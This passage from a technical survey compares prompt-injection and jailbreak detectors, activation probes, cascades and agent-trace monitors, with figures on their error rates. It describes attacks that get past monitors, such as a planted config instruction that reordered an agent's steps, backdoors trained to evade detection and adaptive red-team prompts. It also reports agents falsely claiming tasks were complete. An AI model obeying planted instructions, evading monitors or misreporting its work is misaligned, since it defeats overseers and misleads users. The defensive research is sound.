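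*RAISED* (2026) describes one way to connect the detector to an agent. The application scores each new tool result, and if the detector classifies it as an injection, the application replaces the entire result with a short notice before the agent reads it. This keeps a planted instruction away from the model, but a false alarm on a support ticket removes the whole ticket, and the agent has to continue without it.

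Meta includes Prompt Guard 2 in LlamaFirewall, an open-source package that the company uses in production. The package combines it with two other detectors (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). One inspects an agent's written reasoning for signs that someone has redirected the agent, and the other searches generated code for security flaws. Developers can add their own checks by writing a text pattern or a prompt for a judge model.

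Microsoft and Google sell detection as a cloud service. Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, has one check for attacks by the user and another for instructions hidden in documents. The document check can run on tool results as well as on user input. Customers choose whether a detection blocks the request or only adds a note to the result.

Google's Model Armor lets customers choose how confident the detector must be before it flags something. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting at the medium level for prompt injection, and at the high level for Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, to avoid false alarms. Model Armor scores each prompt and response independently and keeps no conversation history, so it lacks the context that an exchange classifier has. Neither company's guide gives error rates. Google describes the risk of false alarms only as "very low",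 "moderate" or "high", and customers can't estimate from these labels how many users will be affected.

Independent numbers are easier to find for open models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the report on a competing detector, compares several recent ones:

| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Recall on English injections | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 3% | 10% | 90% | 72 ms |
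| Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 | 4% | 26% | 85% | 243 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 43% | 71% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% | 38% | 66% | 86 ms |

The first two columns of rates come from the report's "clean" test set, and the injection recall comes from a separate set. The newer models from other developers miss far fewer attacks than Meta's Llama Guard series, and larger models are not always better detectors. But developers of a rival product have an interest in how such comparisons turn out, and the results can change substantially with the test set.

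### Harmless text that sets off the detectors

Attacks often contain words such as "ignore" and "instructions", and a classifier can learn to react to those words instead of to the attack. It might then flag a driver's question about whether to ignore a warning light. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test for this problem. Its developers ranked words by frequency in harmless and in malicious datasets and picked those with the largest differences in rank. Language models then wrote harmless sentences containing these trigger words and checked them for harmful content.

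*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.7%. Each group contains only about 113 prompts, so 3.5% is four false alarms and 2.7% is three, too few to rank those two models. NotInject also contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Several of these models look for harmful content in general, not for injections.

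*CAPTURE* (2025) made the test more realistic by placing the same trigger words in harmless requests that suit a particular application, such as a programming assistant or a film guide. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 prompts about security, instructions and related subjects from public datasets and wrote another 600 designed to resemble attacks. Two people judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they disagreed on only one.

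The best detector that the two researchers trained themselves looked excellent on an ordinary test. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.988, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. On the security-related prompts from public datasets, it wrongly flagged 31%. Existing detectors, used with their default settings, also had trouble:

| Detector | Recall on ordinary test attacks | False positive rate on all 1,472 difficult harmless prompts |
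|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| List of keywords and patterns | 3.5% | 22.9% |

Prompt Guard 2's recall of 36.9% is far below the 97.5% that Meta reports. This is probably partly because Shire and Kim count many kinds of manipulation as attacks, while Meta's detector looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions. The thresholds also differ. A developer who wants to catch everything in Shire and Kim's collection shouldn't rely on Meta's figure, but neither result shows how the detector would perform on a particular application's traffic.

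Raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarms would also let many attacks through. In one training run, the best detector scored 32% of the difficult harmless prompts at 0.9 or higher and 63% at 0.1 or lower, with few in between, so its false alarms were confident mistakes. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, and none reached an F1 of 0.95 while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the security-related prompts from public datasets.

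More training on harmless examples that look like attacks helped only partly. It almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that Shire and Kim wrote themselves, but left most of the false alarms on prompts from public datasets. The extra examples resembled the ones they wrote, so the detectors may have learned that style. Examples from real traffic might work better. Shire and Kim did not test this, though Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends fine-tuning on an application's own data.

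How often a detector wrongly flags prompts in a live application depends on how often users write about such subjects. These tests deliberately concentrate difficult prompts, so their 31% rate doesn't predict the rate in live use. If 1% of an application's harmless traffic resembled Shire and Kim's public prompts and the rest resembled their ordinary ones, their best detector would wrongly flag about 1.5% of that traffic. At a security-training company where half the harmless traffic resembled the public prompts, it would wrongly flag about 16%.

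A developer can find out by running the detector without letting it block anything. Google recommends starting in this mode and studying the logs before turning on blocking. It also suggests giving users a way to report wrong blocks. Microsoft's advice for reducing false alarms includes switching from blocking to annotation and exempting trusted sources from document scanning. An exemption is safe only if outsiders can't write to the source, which rules out a ticket system that accepts messages from customers.

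## Probes on the model's internal states, and cascades

A text classifier has to convert a conversation into internal numbers, called activations, before it can judge it. This repeats work that the protected model has already done to answer the conversation. An activation probe avoids the repetition by reading the protected model's activations. Google runs probes in live versions of Gemini, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) lists activation classifiers among OpenAI's monitoring tools.

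### A linear probe and its cost

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of *d* numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>d</sub>*. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant *b*:

*z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>* + *b*.

This total, the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

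*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95 and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. The detector raises an alert when *p* passes the threshold.

Training sets the probe's weights from labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary through the space of activations, with high scores on one side and low scores on the other. This is often enough, because language models tend to represent many concepts as directions in that space. When it isn't, a developer can add a small neural network before the probe's final sum.

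Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much arithmetic is needed to run a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. The probe has 188,416 weights, and each requires one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, requires about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

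Running a probe on live traffic still slows the server, which has to move the activations to the probe and wait for its score. Alfano and colleagues measured this on a large model that ran on four graphics processors and served 64 users at once. When the probe shared one of those processors, the server's output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20%, because five processors were producing slightly less than four had without the probe. The engineering is also fiddly because vLLM batches many users' requests together, so Khatri's adapter has to match each row of a batch to the right request before a probe can score it.

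A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. An operator who changes models has to train a new probe, whereas a text classifier can stay in place.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe gives a score for each token, but an operator usually wants one decision about a whole prompt. Researchers call this step pooling. Four methods are common:

- The mean averages the logits of all tokens.
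- A moving average gives recent tokens more weight. After each token the probe computes *E<sub>t</sub>* = α*z<sub>t</sub>* + (1 − α)*E*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, and the highest value of *E* becomes the score.
- Attention learns which tokens matter. A second set of weights gives each token an importance *a<sub>t</sub>*, and the score is the weighted average Σ *e*<sup>*a<sub>t</sub>*</sup>*z<sub>t</sub>* / Σ *e*<sup>*a<sub>t</sub>*</sup>.
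- The maximum of rolling means averages the logits in every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

The differences matter most when a short harmful passage sits in a long text. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens with a logit of 4 each, and ordinary code has a logit of −1 per token. The threshold is 0, the moving average uses α = 0.5, and the attention probe gives suspicious tokens 20 times the weight of others. The last column instead shows a long harmless text in which a single stray token has a logit of 8.

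| Pooling method | Request alone | Request within 100,000 tokens | Harmless text with one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | −0.99 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 4.0 | −0.81 | −1.0 |
| Moving average, highest value | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Highest single token | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.1 |

The mean misses the request because it averages the harmful tokens with 99,800 harmless ones. Attention helps a little, but a twentyfold weight can't make up for harmless tokens that outnumber the harmful ones by 499 to one. The moving average and the single-token maximum catch the request but also flag the stray token. Only the maximum of rolling means gets all three cases right, because it requires several suspicious tokens in a row and isn't affected by the length of the rest of the text.

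The best pooling method depends on what the probe is meant to detect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for spotting conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, the plain mean and a related weighted average did best. The researchers think this is because the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it, while a maximum reflects the few most alarming words. An attack can be a single sentence in a long document, so there is more reason to use a maximum when detecting attacks.

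### Scoring a response while the model writes it

A probe that monitors a response has to score it before it is complete, but its training labels usually describe complete exchanges. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one continues harmlessly and the other explains how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmless in the first answer and harmful in the second, so the probe would learn to give it a score of about 0.5 even though it contains nothing wrong.

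Cunningham and colleagues make two changes to avoid this. First, they smooth the logits during training by averaging each with the 15 before it, so that one odd token can't decide the result. In live use they switch to a moving average, which needs only one stored number per response instead of sixteen. Second, they weight the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe thinks the text is at that point:

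*L* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *v<sub>t</sub>* *B*(*y*, *p<sub>t</sub>*), with *v<sub>t</sub>* = *e*<sup>*z<sub>t</sub>*/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *e*<sup>*z<sub>s</sub>*/τ</sup>.

Here *B* is the cross-entropy penalty that the text classifiers also use, *z<sub>t</sub>* is the smoothed logit, and τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1.

If four positions have logits of −4, −4, −4 and 2, the last one receives 99.3% of the weight. If the response is harmful, the total penalty is about 0.16, compared with 3.05 for a plain average, so calling the opening harmless adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the response is harmless, the penalty is about 2.11 instead of 0.54. The penalty for one confident false alarm is nearly four times as large as under a plain average, which suits a detector that stops a response at the first alarm.

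The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak the model, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Each change reduced successful attacks, and combining the two worked best. Probes that read all layers also did better than probes that read only a few. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned text classifiers and nearly as well as the larger, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

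More precise labels are another way to solve the problem. Alfano and colleagues labelled each passage of a session separately and trained a recurrent probe, which carries a summary of the conversation forward from token to token. They compared it with the same kind of probe trained on one label per session. The measure was the area under the ROC curve below a 10% false positive rate, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For locating harmful requests, the probe trained on passage labels scored 0.90 and the one trained on session labels scored 0.64. For deciding whether a session contained any harm, session labels were slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95. An operator who only reviews sessions afterwards could probably skip labelling each passage.

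Even with detailed labels, the alarm often came late. The main version of the probe was set to flag about 5% of harmless sessions. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, it first raised an alarm within the first harmful passage in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168.

### Google's tests on Gemini

In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested how well different probes work on inputs unlike their training data. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they read only the input, not the response. Their training set was small and its inputs were almost all short, with 1,928 attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 longer conversations.

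The test data covered nine situations. Some were harmless, including everyday coding requests, questions from security professionals that resemble attacks, and coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Others were real attacks in short, multi-turn and very long forms, along with known jailbreaks and 431 prompts from an automated red-teaming system. Each probe used the threshold that scored best on separate validation data, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the comparison judge, gives a yes-or-no decision, so it has no threshold to tune.

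| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
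| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The first column shows that the dilution in the invented example also happens in practice. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe missed 88% of them, although it handled known jailbreaks well. The moving average caught the long attacks but flagged one in seven long harmless prompts. The team selected a probe that combines two methods by computing attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest.

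Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much because the full set of long-prompt activations doesn't fit in the processors' memory and has to be loaded in parts. A better pooling method worked nearly as well at no extra cost, which is useful for operators whose users paste in whole code repositories.

The selected probe, however, missed 42% of the adaptive red-team prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, missed 21%. With a stricter threshold that reduced false alarms further, the probe missed 70%. Pooling can't help when the probe doesn't score the individual tokens as suspicious, and the team concludes that its techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

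### Probes compared with text monitors

In Google's comparison, the judge did slightly better overall than the selected probe, with a weighted error of 2.0% against 2.6%. Results in other comparisons range from a clear loss for probes to a clear win.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on existing datasets, most of them written by people. The probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. They achieved a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a million times less computation. The difference is larger than in the earlier calculation because these probes read a single layer. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither method could work alone where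 a false alarm directly affects a user.

The probe also made the kind of mistake that text classifiers make. It flagged a question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended application improved the results, and with more of them the probe outperformed every text monitor that relied on prompting.

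Alfano and colleagues compared a probe with three text monitors, setting thresholds to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions. The probe caught 65% of harmful passages, while the best monitor caught 37%. But the probe had learned from more than a million labelled passages, and the monitors were general-purpose models with written instructions, so the gap may be due more to training than to the use of activations. On single cybersecurity requests outside a long agent session, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92% of harmful sessions from the researchers' synthetic campaign but only 73% of those from real deployments.

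Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a more serious warning about trusting a good AUROC. In one experiment, a small open model acting as an agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction. A probe then predicted whether the agent would obey over ten attempts at each case, with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao set a threshold on separate data to limit false alarms to at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. If the cases were independent, a true recall above about 9% would be unlikely.

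The repeated attempts explain part of this. False alarms add up over attempts, as they do over the segments of a long document. A 5% rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts, so keeping the rate per case at 5% requires a much stricter threshold. An application that runs each task once could use a less strict one. Gao had also planned for at least 40 positive cases and labels the result as insufficiently supported. In two other experiments, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% at the 5% setting, so the total failure isn't typical.

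Gao's calculation of how much data a threshold requires applies more widely. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most α, the operator needs

*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% limit, *m* is 59 harmless cases. For a 0.1% limit, which might suit a busy service, it is about 3,000, and all of them must resemble the traffic the detector will process. In one experiment, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit, and therefore set no threshold.

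### Detection without examples of attacks

All these probes learn from labelled attacks. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) instead applies anomaly detection to a model's activations. Dorothy Denning had proposed this method for computer accounts. The detector needs 200 harmless examples and no attacks.

Each layer of a language model adjusts the result of the one before. Min and colleagues expect these adjustments to follow a regular pattern on ordinary inputs and to jump when an input pushes the model off course. At the last token of the prompt, they compute the change between consecutive layers, δ<sub>*l*</sub> = *h*<sub>*l*+1</sub> − *h<sub>l</sub>*, where *h<sub>l</sub>* is the list of activations at layer *l*. They then measure how unusual that change is:

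*s<sub>l</sub>* = √ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ((δ<sub>*l,i*</sub> − μ<sub>*l,i*</sub>) / σ<sub>*l,i*</sub>)².

The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number come from the harmless examples. Dividing by σ makes the detector sensitive to numbers that normally vary little. A deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the sum if σ is 0.1, but only 0.25 if σ is 1.

A second step puts the layers' scores on a common scale and combines them into one distance, accounting for which layers' scores normally rise and fall together. With only 200 calibration examples and up to 48 layers, estimates of those relationships are noisy, so the researchers pull them towards a simpler pattern. They set the threshold to flag 10% of harmless inputs, scoring each example against statistics from the other 199.

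The researchers tested the method on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It flagged every prompt injection that carried a plain-text instruction. When the injected material was program code and the task was answering questions about code, it caught 43–100%, depending on the model. It caught 92–100% of one family of jailbreaks and 62–100% of two others. It also worked against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a secret trigger. On two of the models, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered backdoors on average. Monitoring changed the speed of the two models they timed by less than 0.1%.

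The detector's false positive rate is 12–22%, above the intended 10% and far too high for a detector that blocks users. The 200 baseline examples must come from the application itself, because general instructions didn't work for email or code. The detector looks for unusual inputs, which aren't necessarily attacks, and it can miss harmful requests that are plainly worded. On one model it flagged only 27% of harmful requests that made no attempt at a jailbreak. When an attacker who knew the method trained backdoors to avoid it, the attack's success rate rose to 76.5% in the worst of three tests.

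A detector like this could still help a company that runs a downloaded model and has no example attacks to train on, if something more accurate checks its alerts.

### The two-threshold rule and its cost

A cascade provides that second check. In the version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe gives every prompt a score *s*, and two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges:

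- If *s* ≤ τ<sub>1</sub>, the prompt passes.
- If *s* ≥ τ<sub>2</sub>, the detector flags it.
- If *s* lies between them, a larger model reads the prompt and decides.

If the first stage costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per item, the second costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *p* of items reaches the second, the average cost per item is

*C* = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *p* × *c*<sub>2</sub>.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier two-stage system at Anthropic in which the first stage, a text classifier, used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With *c*<sub>2</sub> = 1, the average compute per item is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of this, or 77%, which matches the researchers' figure. Sending fewer items to the second stage would therefore have saved little, since even an escalation rate of zero would have cut compute by only 23%.

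A probe reduces *c*<sub>1</sub> to almost zero. If it escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average compute is about 0.055, just over an eighth of 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold saving for their production system, which has that escalation rate.

When the first stage passes an attack, the second never checks it, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the share of attacks that the first stage flags or escalates. Suppose the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and 10% of harmless items, and the second flags 95% of those attacks and 1% of those harmless items. The cascade then catches 93% of all attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless items. The operator can therefore tolerate a 10% false positive rate in the first stage, but not many missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly set their first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known red-team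 examples.

The Gemini rule also lets the probe flag a prompt on its own when its score is very high. This saves some computation, but a false alarm with a very high score then goes unchecked. Anthropic uses a single threshold and sends everything above it to the second stage, so the probe alone can't cause a refusal. That seems safer when the detector blocks users, because classifiers often give harmless text high scores.

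On the point estimates, Google's cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than either alone. Even a setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The error was lowest when the probe deferred 8% of prompts to Flash, according to the main text, or about 3%, according to an appendix. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

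McKenzie and colleagues used a different escalation rule. They sent the items closest to the probe's median score to a second detector and averaged the two detectors' results. Sending 40% of cases to one fine-tuned monitor and leaving the rest to the probe worked as well as running that monitor on every case. However, their test sets were half high-stakes and half not, so the median fell near the boundary between the two groups. In live traffic, where attacks are rare, the median request is harmless, so this rule would escalate the wrong items. An operator would need to set the thresholds much higher.

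### Why probes and classifiers make different mistakes

Combining a probe with a text classifier can improve detection as well as save money. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits of different pairs of detectors and found that a probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. This combination also beat a pair of text classifiers, even though the second text classifier costs far more to run than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a text monitor could improve on the probe even when the monitor was the weaker of the two.

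Averaging helps most when the detectors make errors on different items. If two scores have errors of equal size and correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either score. The variance falls by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9, and by 25% when it is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues ranked jailbreak attempts by each detector's score, and the two text classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's was to the larger classifier's. All three were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from how they process the text. The text classifiers are language models that process the conversation themselves, while the probe uses the internal states of the larger model that is about to answer. If a small classifier misinterprets an attack but the large model's internal states represent the request correctly, the probe may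 still pick up that information.

Gao points out that the model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information that the input lacks. An ideal classifier given the same input could do at least as well as a probe. A probe's advantage is practical, because it lets a small classifier use what a very large model has already computed, with almost no extra computation.

The results for combined detectors may not hold against attackers who adapt, because the researchers measured the correlation on recorded attacks. They also chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which somewhat inflates the results, although equal weights were nearly as good. A replay by Alfano and colleagues has a similar limitation, because the automated attacker had never faced their probe. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.3%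 to 0.6%, but even against this attacker, 16 of 88 harmful tasks still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged.

### Anthropic's production system

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* puts these pieces together to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt, examines the exchange as well. The system then combines their logits:

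*z* = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. If the probe gives 5 instead, the result is 1.40, and the classifier's score may not be enough to outweigh the probe's.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

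| | First-generation design | Exchange classifier | Two text classifiers in a cascade | Probe and classifier in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, relative to the first | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 red-team queries | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of production traffic refused or flagged | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

Part of the large fall in compute came from newer, more efficient classifiers, which alone cut the second stage's compute to a third. Much of the rest follows from the cascade formula. Sharma and colleagues found that the first-generation design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model. If it still did, 3.5% of that would be less than one percentage point.

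The evidence on robustness is thinner. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, and they found one serious vulnerability. It didn't produce detailed enough answers to all eight target questions to count as a universal jailbreak. If the new system had the same vulnerability rate as the earlier cascade, red-teamers would be expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the first-generation rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that robustness didn't collapse as a result of the large saving, but they can't establish that the new system is more robust than the one before it.

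Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that their own version of the older design refused, as the table shows. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first generation, which suggests a reduction of almost 90%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The figures also come from different periods, since those for the earlier systems cover the first week after each deployment.

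These percentages are flag rates, which include correct refusals, so they are not false positive rates. Suppose one request in 10,000 were a real attack and the system caught 90% of such attacks. Correct flags would then make up 0.009% of traffic, and the false positive rate would be about 0.041%. With no attacks, every flag would be false, and the false positive rate would equal the flag rate of 0.05%. When attacks are this rare, the flag rate is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate, but it doesn't measure how many attacks in live traffic the system missed.

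## Detecting abnormal behaviour in agent sessions

A detector that judges each message well can still miss an attack on an agent, because the harm may lie in how ordinary steps are combined. *TraceAegis* describes a technology company's agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, retrieves and analyses code, runs the code to verify the findings, and then writes a report. In a red-team exercise, text planted in a configuration file led the agent to write the report before verifying the findings. Both steps occur in every run, and the file contained no openly hostile wording, so a detector could identify the attack only by comparing the order of the steps with the usual one.

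False alarms also add up over a session, as they do over the segments of a long document. Tasks in a benchmark that Uber built from its own experience with agents average 28.5 tool calls. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless calls and its errors were independent, it would flag about a quarter of harmless sessions of that length.

A detector can instead judge the whole trace. It can compare the trace with a profile of normal runs, apply a classifier trained on labelled traces, or have a language model read the session and work out what happened.

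### Profiles of normal runs

Profiling applies Dorothy Denning's anomaly detection to tool calls instead of computer accounts. *TraceAegis*, an October 2025 paper from researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, explains the method with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent calls one tool to look up symptom keywords and another to analyse the patient's description. It then calls the relevant departments' tools, which return checklists for the visit.

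The detector looks for two kinds of anomaly. An order anomaly breaks the usual sequence, for example when the agent contacts the orthopaedics department before looking up any symptoms. A meaning anomaly follows a familiar sequence but makes no sense for the case, for example when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

The detector learns the usual order by sorting the tools into levels. The symptom lookup always comes first, so it gets level 1, and the analysis gets level 2. Some patients visit orthopaedics before psychiatry and others visit psychiatry first, so both departments go on level 3. The detector then splits each recorded run into short units that each pass through the levels once. A run that visits two departments becomes two units, each with the lookup, the analysis and one department.

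Splitting greatly reduces the number of normal runs the detector needs. The clinic agent can call 18 departments, so a patient who needs two of them could produce any of 18 × 17 = 306 sequences. A profile of whole sequences would flag any of the 306 it hadn't seen, while the split version has to learn only 18 units. However, a detector that checks each unit separately may miss departments that are suspicious only in combination.

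A language model learns meaning by turning each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules that use the same tools, so that knee pain and arm pain both become accepted reasons for an orthopaedic referral. The detector first checks whether a new run's order is familiar. If it is, the detector checks whether the conditions in the rules hold.

The researchers tested the method on the clinic agent and on a second agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had unfamiliar sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with wrong content. The researchers compared how language models judged traces with the profile and without it. The false positive rates below are derived from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which are consistent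 with a test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces.

| Detector | Clinic: recall | Clinic: false positive rate | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 77.7% | 2.0% | 49.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with profile | 97.0% | 7.7% | 93.3% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | 5.0% | 75.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with profile | 96.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 7.0% |

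The profile raised recall in all four cases and the false positive rate in three. It helped most with meaning anomalies. On the clinic agent, GPT-OSS-120B missed 30 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content without the profile, and one with it. The levels mattered more than the rules. Without the levels, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.50 because the model mixed several departments into one rule.

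In the red-team exercise at the technology company, the detector caught 132 of 140 runs with a disturbed sequence, a recall of 94.3%. Recall doesn't measure how many ordinary runs the detector would have flagged.

These agents are close to ideal for profiling because each follows a fixed workflow. But a coding agent may read files, run tests and search the web in almost any order, so a profile of its normal runs would either accept nearly everything or flag a great deal. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised the same objection about network traffic. A profile also depends on clean training data. The method in *TraceAegis* keeps every relationship it finds between tools, and later data cannot remove one, so an attack in the recorded runs would probably count as normal until someone rebuilt the profile.

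### Classifiers trained on labelled traces

An operator with examples of bad sessions can train a classifier on them, as Zavrak did with tool-call content. For at least some problems, even a very simple classifier of this kind can do better than a large language model. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied sessions in which an agent tells the user that a task is complete when it isn't. For example, an airline agent might announce a refund that isn't in the booking database. An operator has to detect this kind of fault from the same kind of trace as an attack.

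One set of traces came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests and a program checks the final state of the database. Of 1,730 failed sessions, 616 ended with the agent falsely claiming success. Advani trained a classifier that counts words and pairs of words, gives rare ones more weight, and adds up the weighted counts, much as a linear probe does with activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. Five language models, each used as a judge with several prompts, never exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the correct outcome.

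The agents' confident closing messages misled the judges. The judges scored sessions with phrases such as "successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the update had happened.

Part of the classifier's advantage might come from the labelling, because Advani used text patterns in the closing message to decide which failures counted as false success. The second set of traces, from AppWorld, avoids this problem. AppWorld is a test with simulated shopping, payment and calendar apps in which each agent records success or failure in a database, and a program checks whether the record is true. The classifier saw only the sequence of calls to the apps and reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54, barely better than guessing. Many of the false successes came from agents that had read data without changing any. The judges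 tended to treat a long series of calls as a sign of progress, even when told that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change.

Like other comparisons with prompted judges, this one is uneven, because the judges had no training examples and were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But at the same flag rate, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge, and they ran about 3,300 times faster. An operator could therefore use a classifier to choose which sessions a person or a stronger model should read.

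The difficulty with attacks is getting labels, because no program can automatically check whether an agent was serving its user or an attacker. A benchmark can automatically check an outcome such as whether a refund exists.

### Google's layered detector

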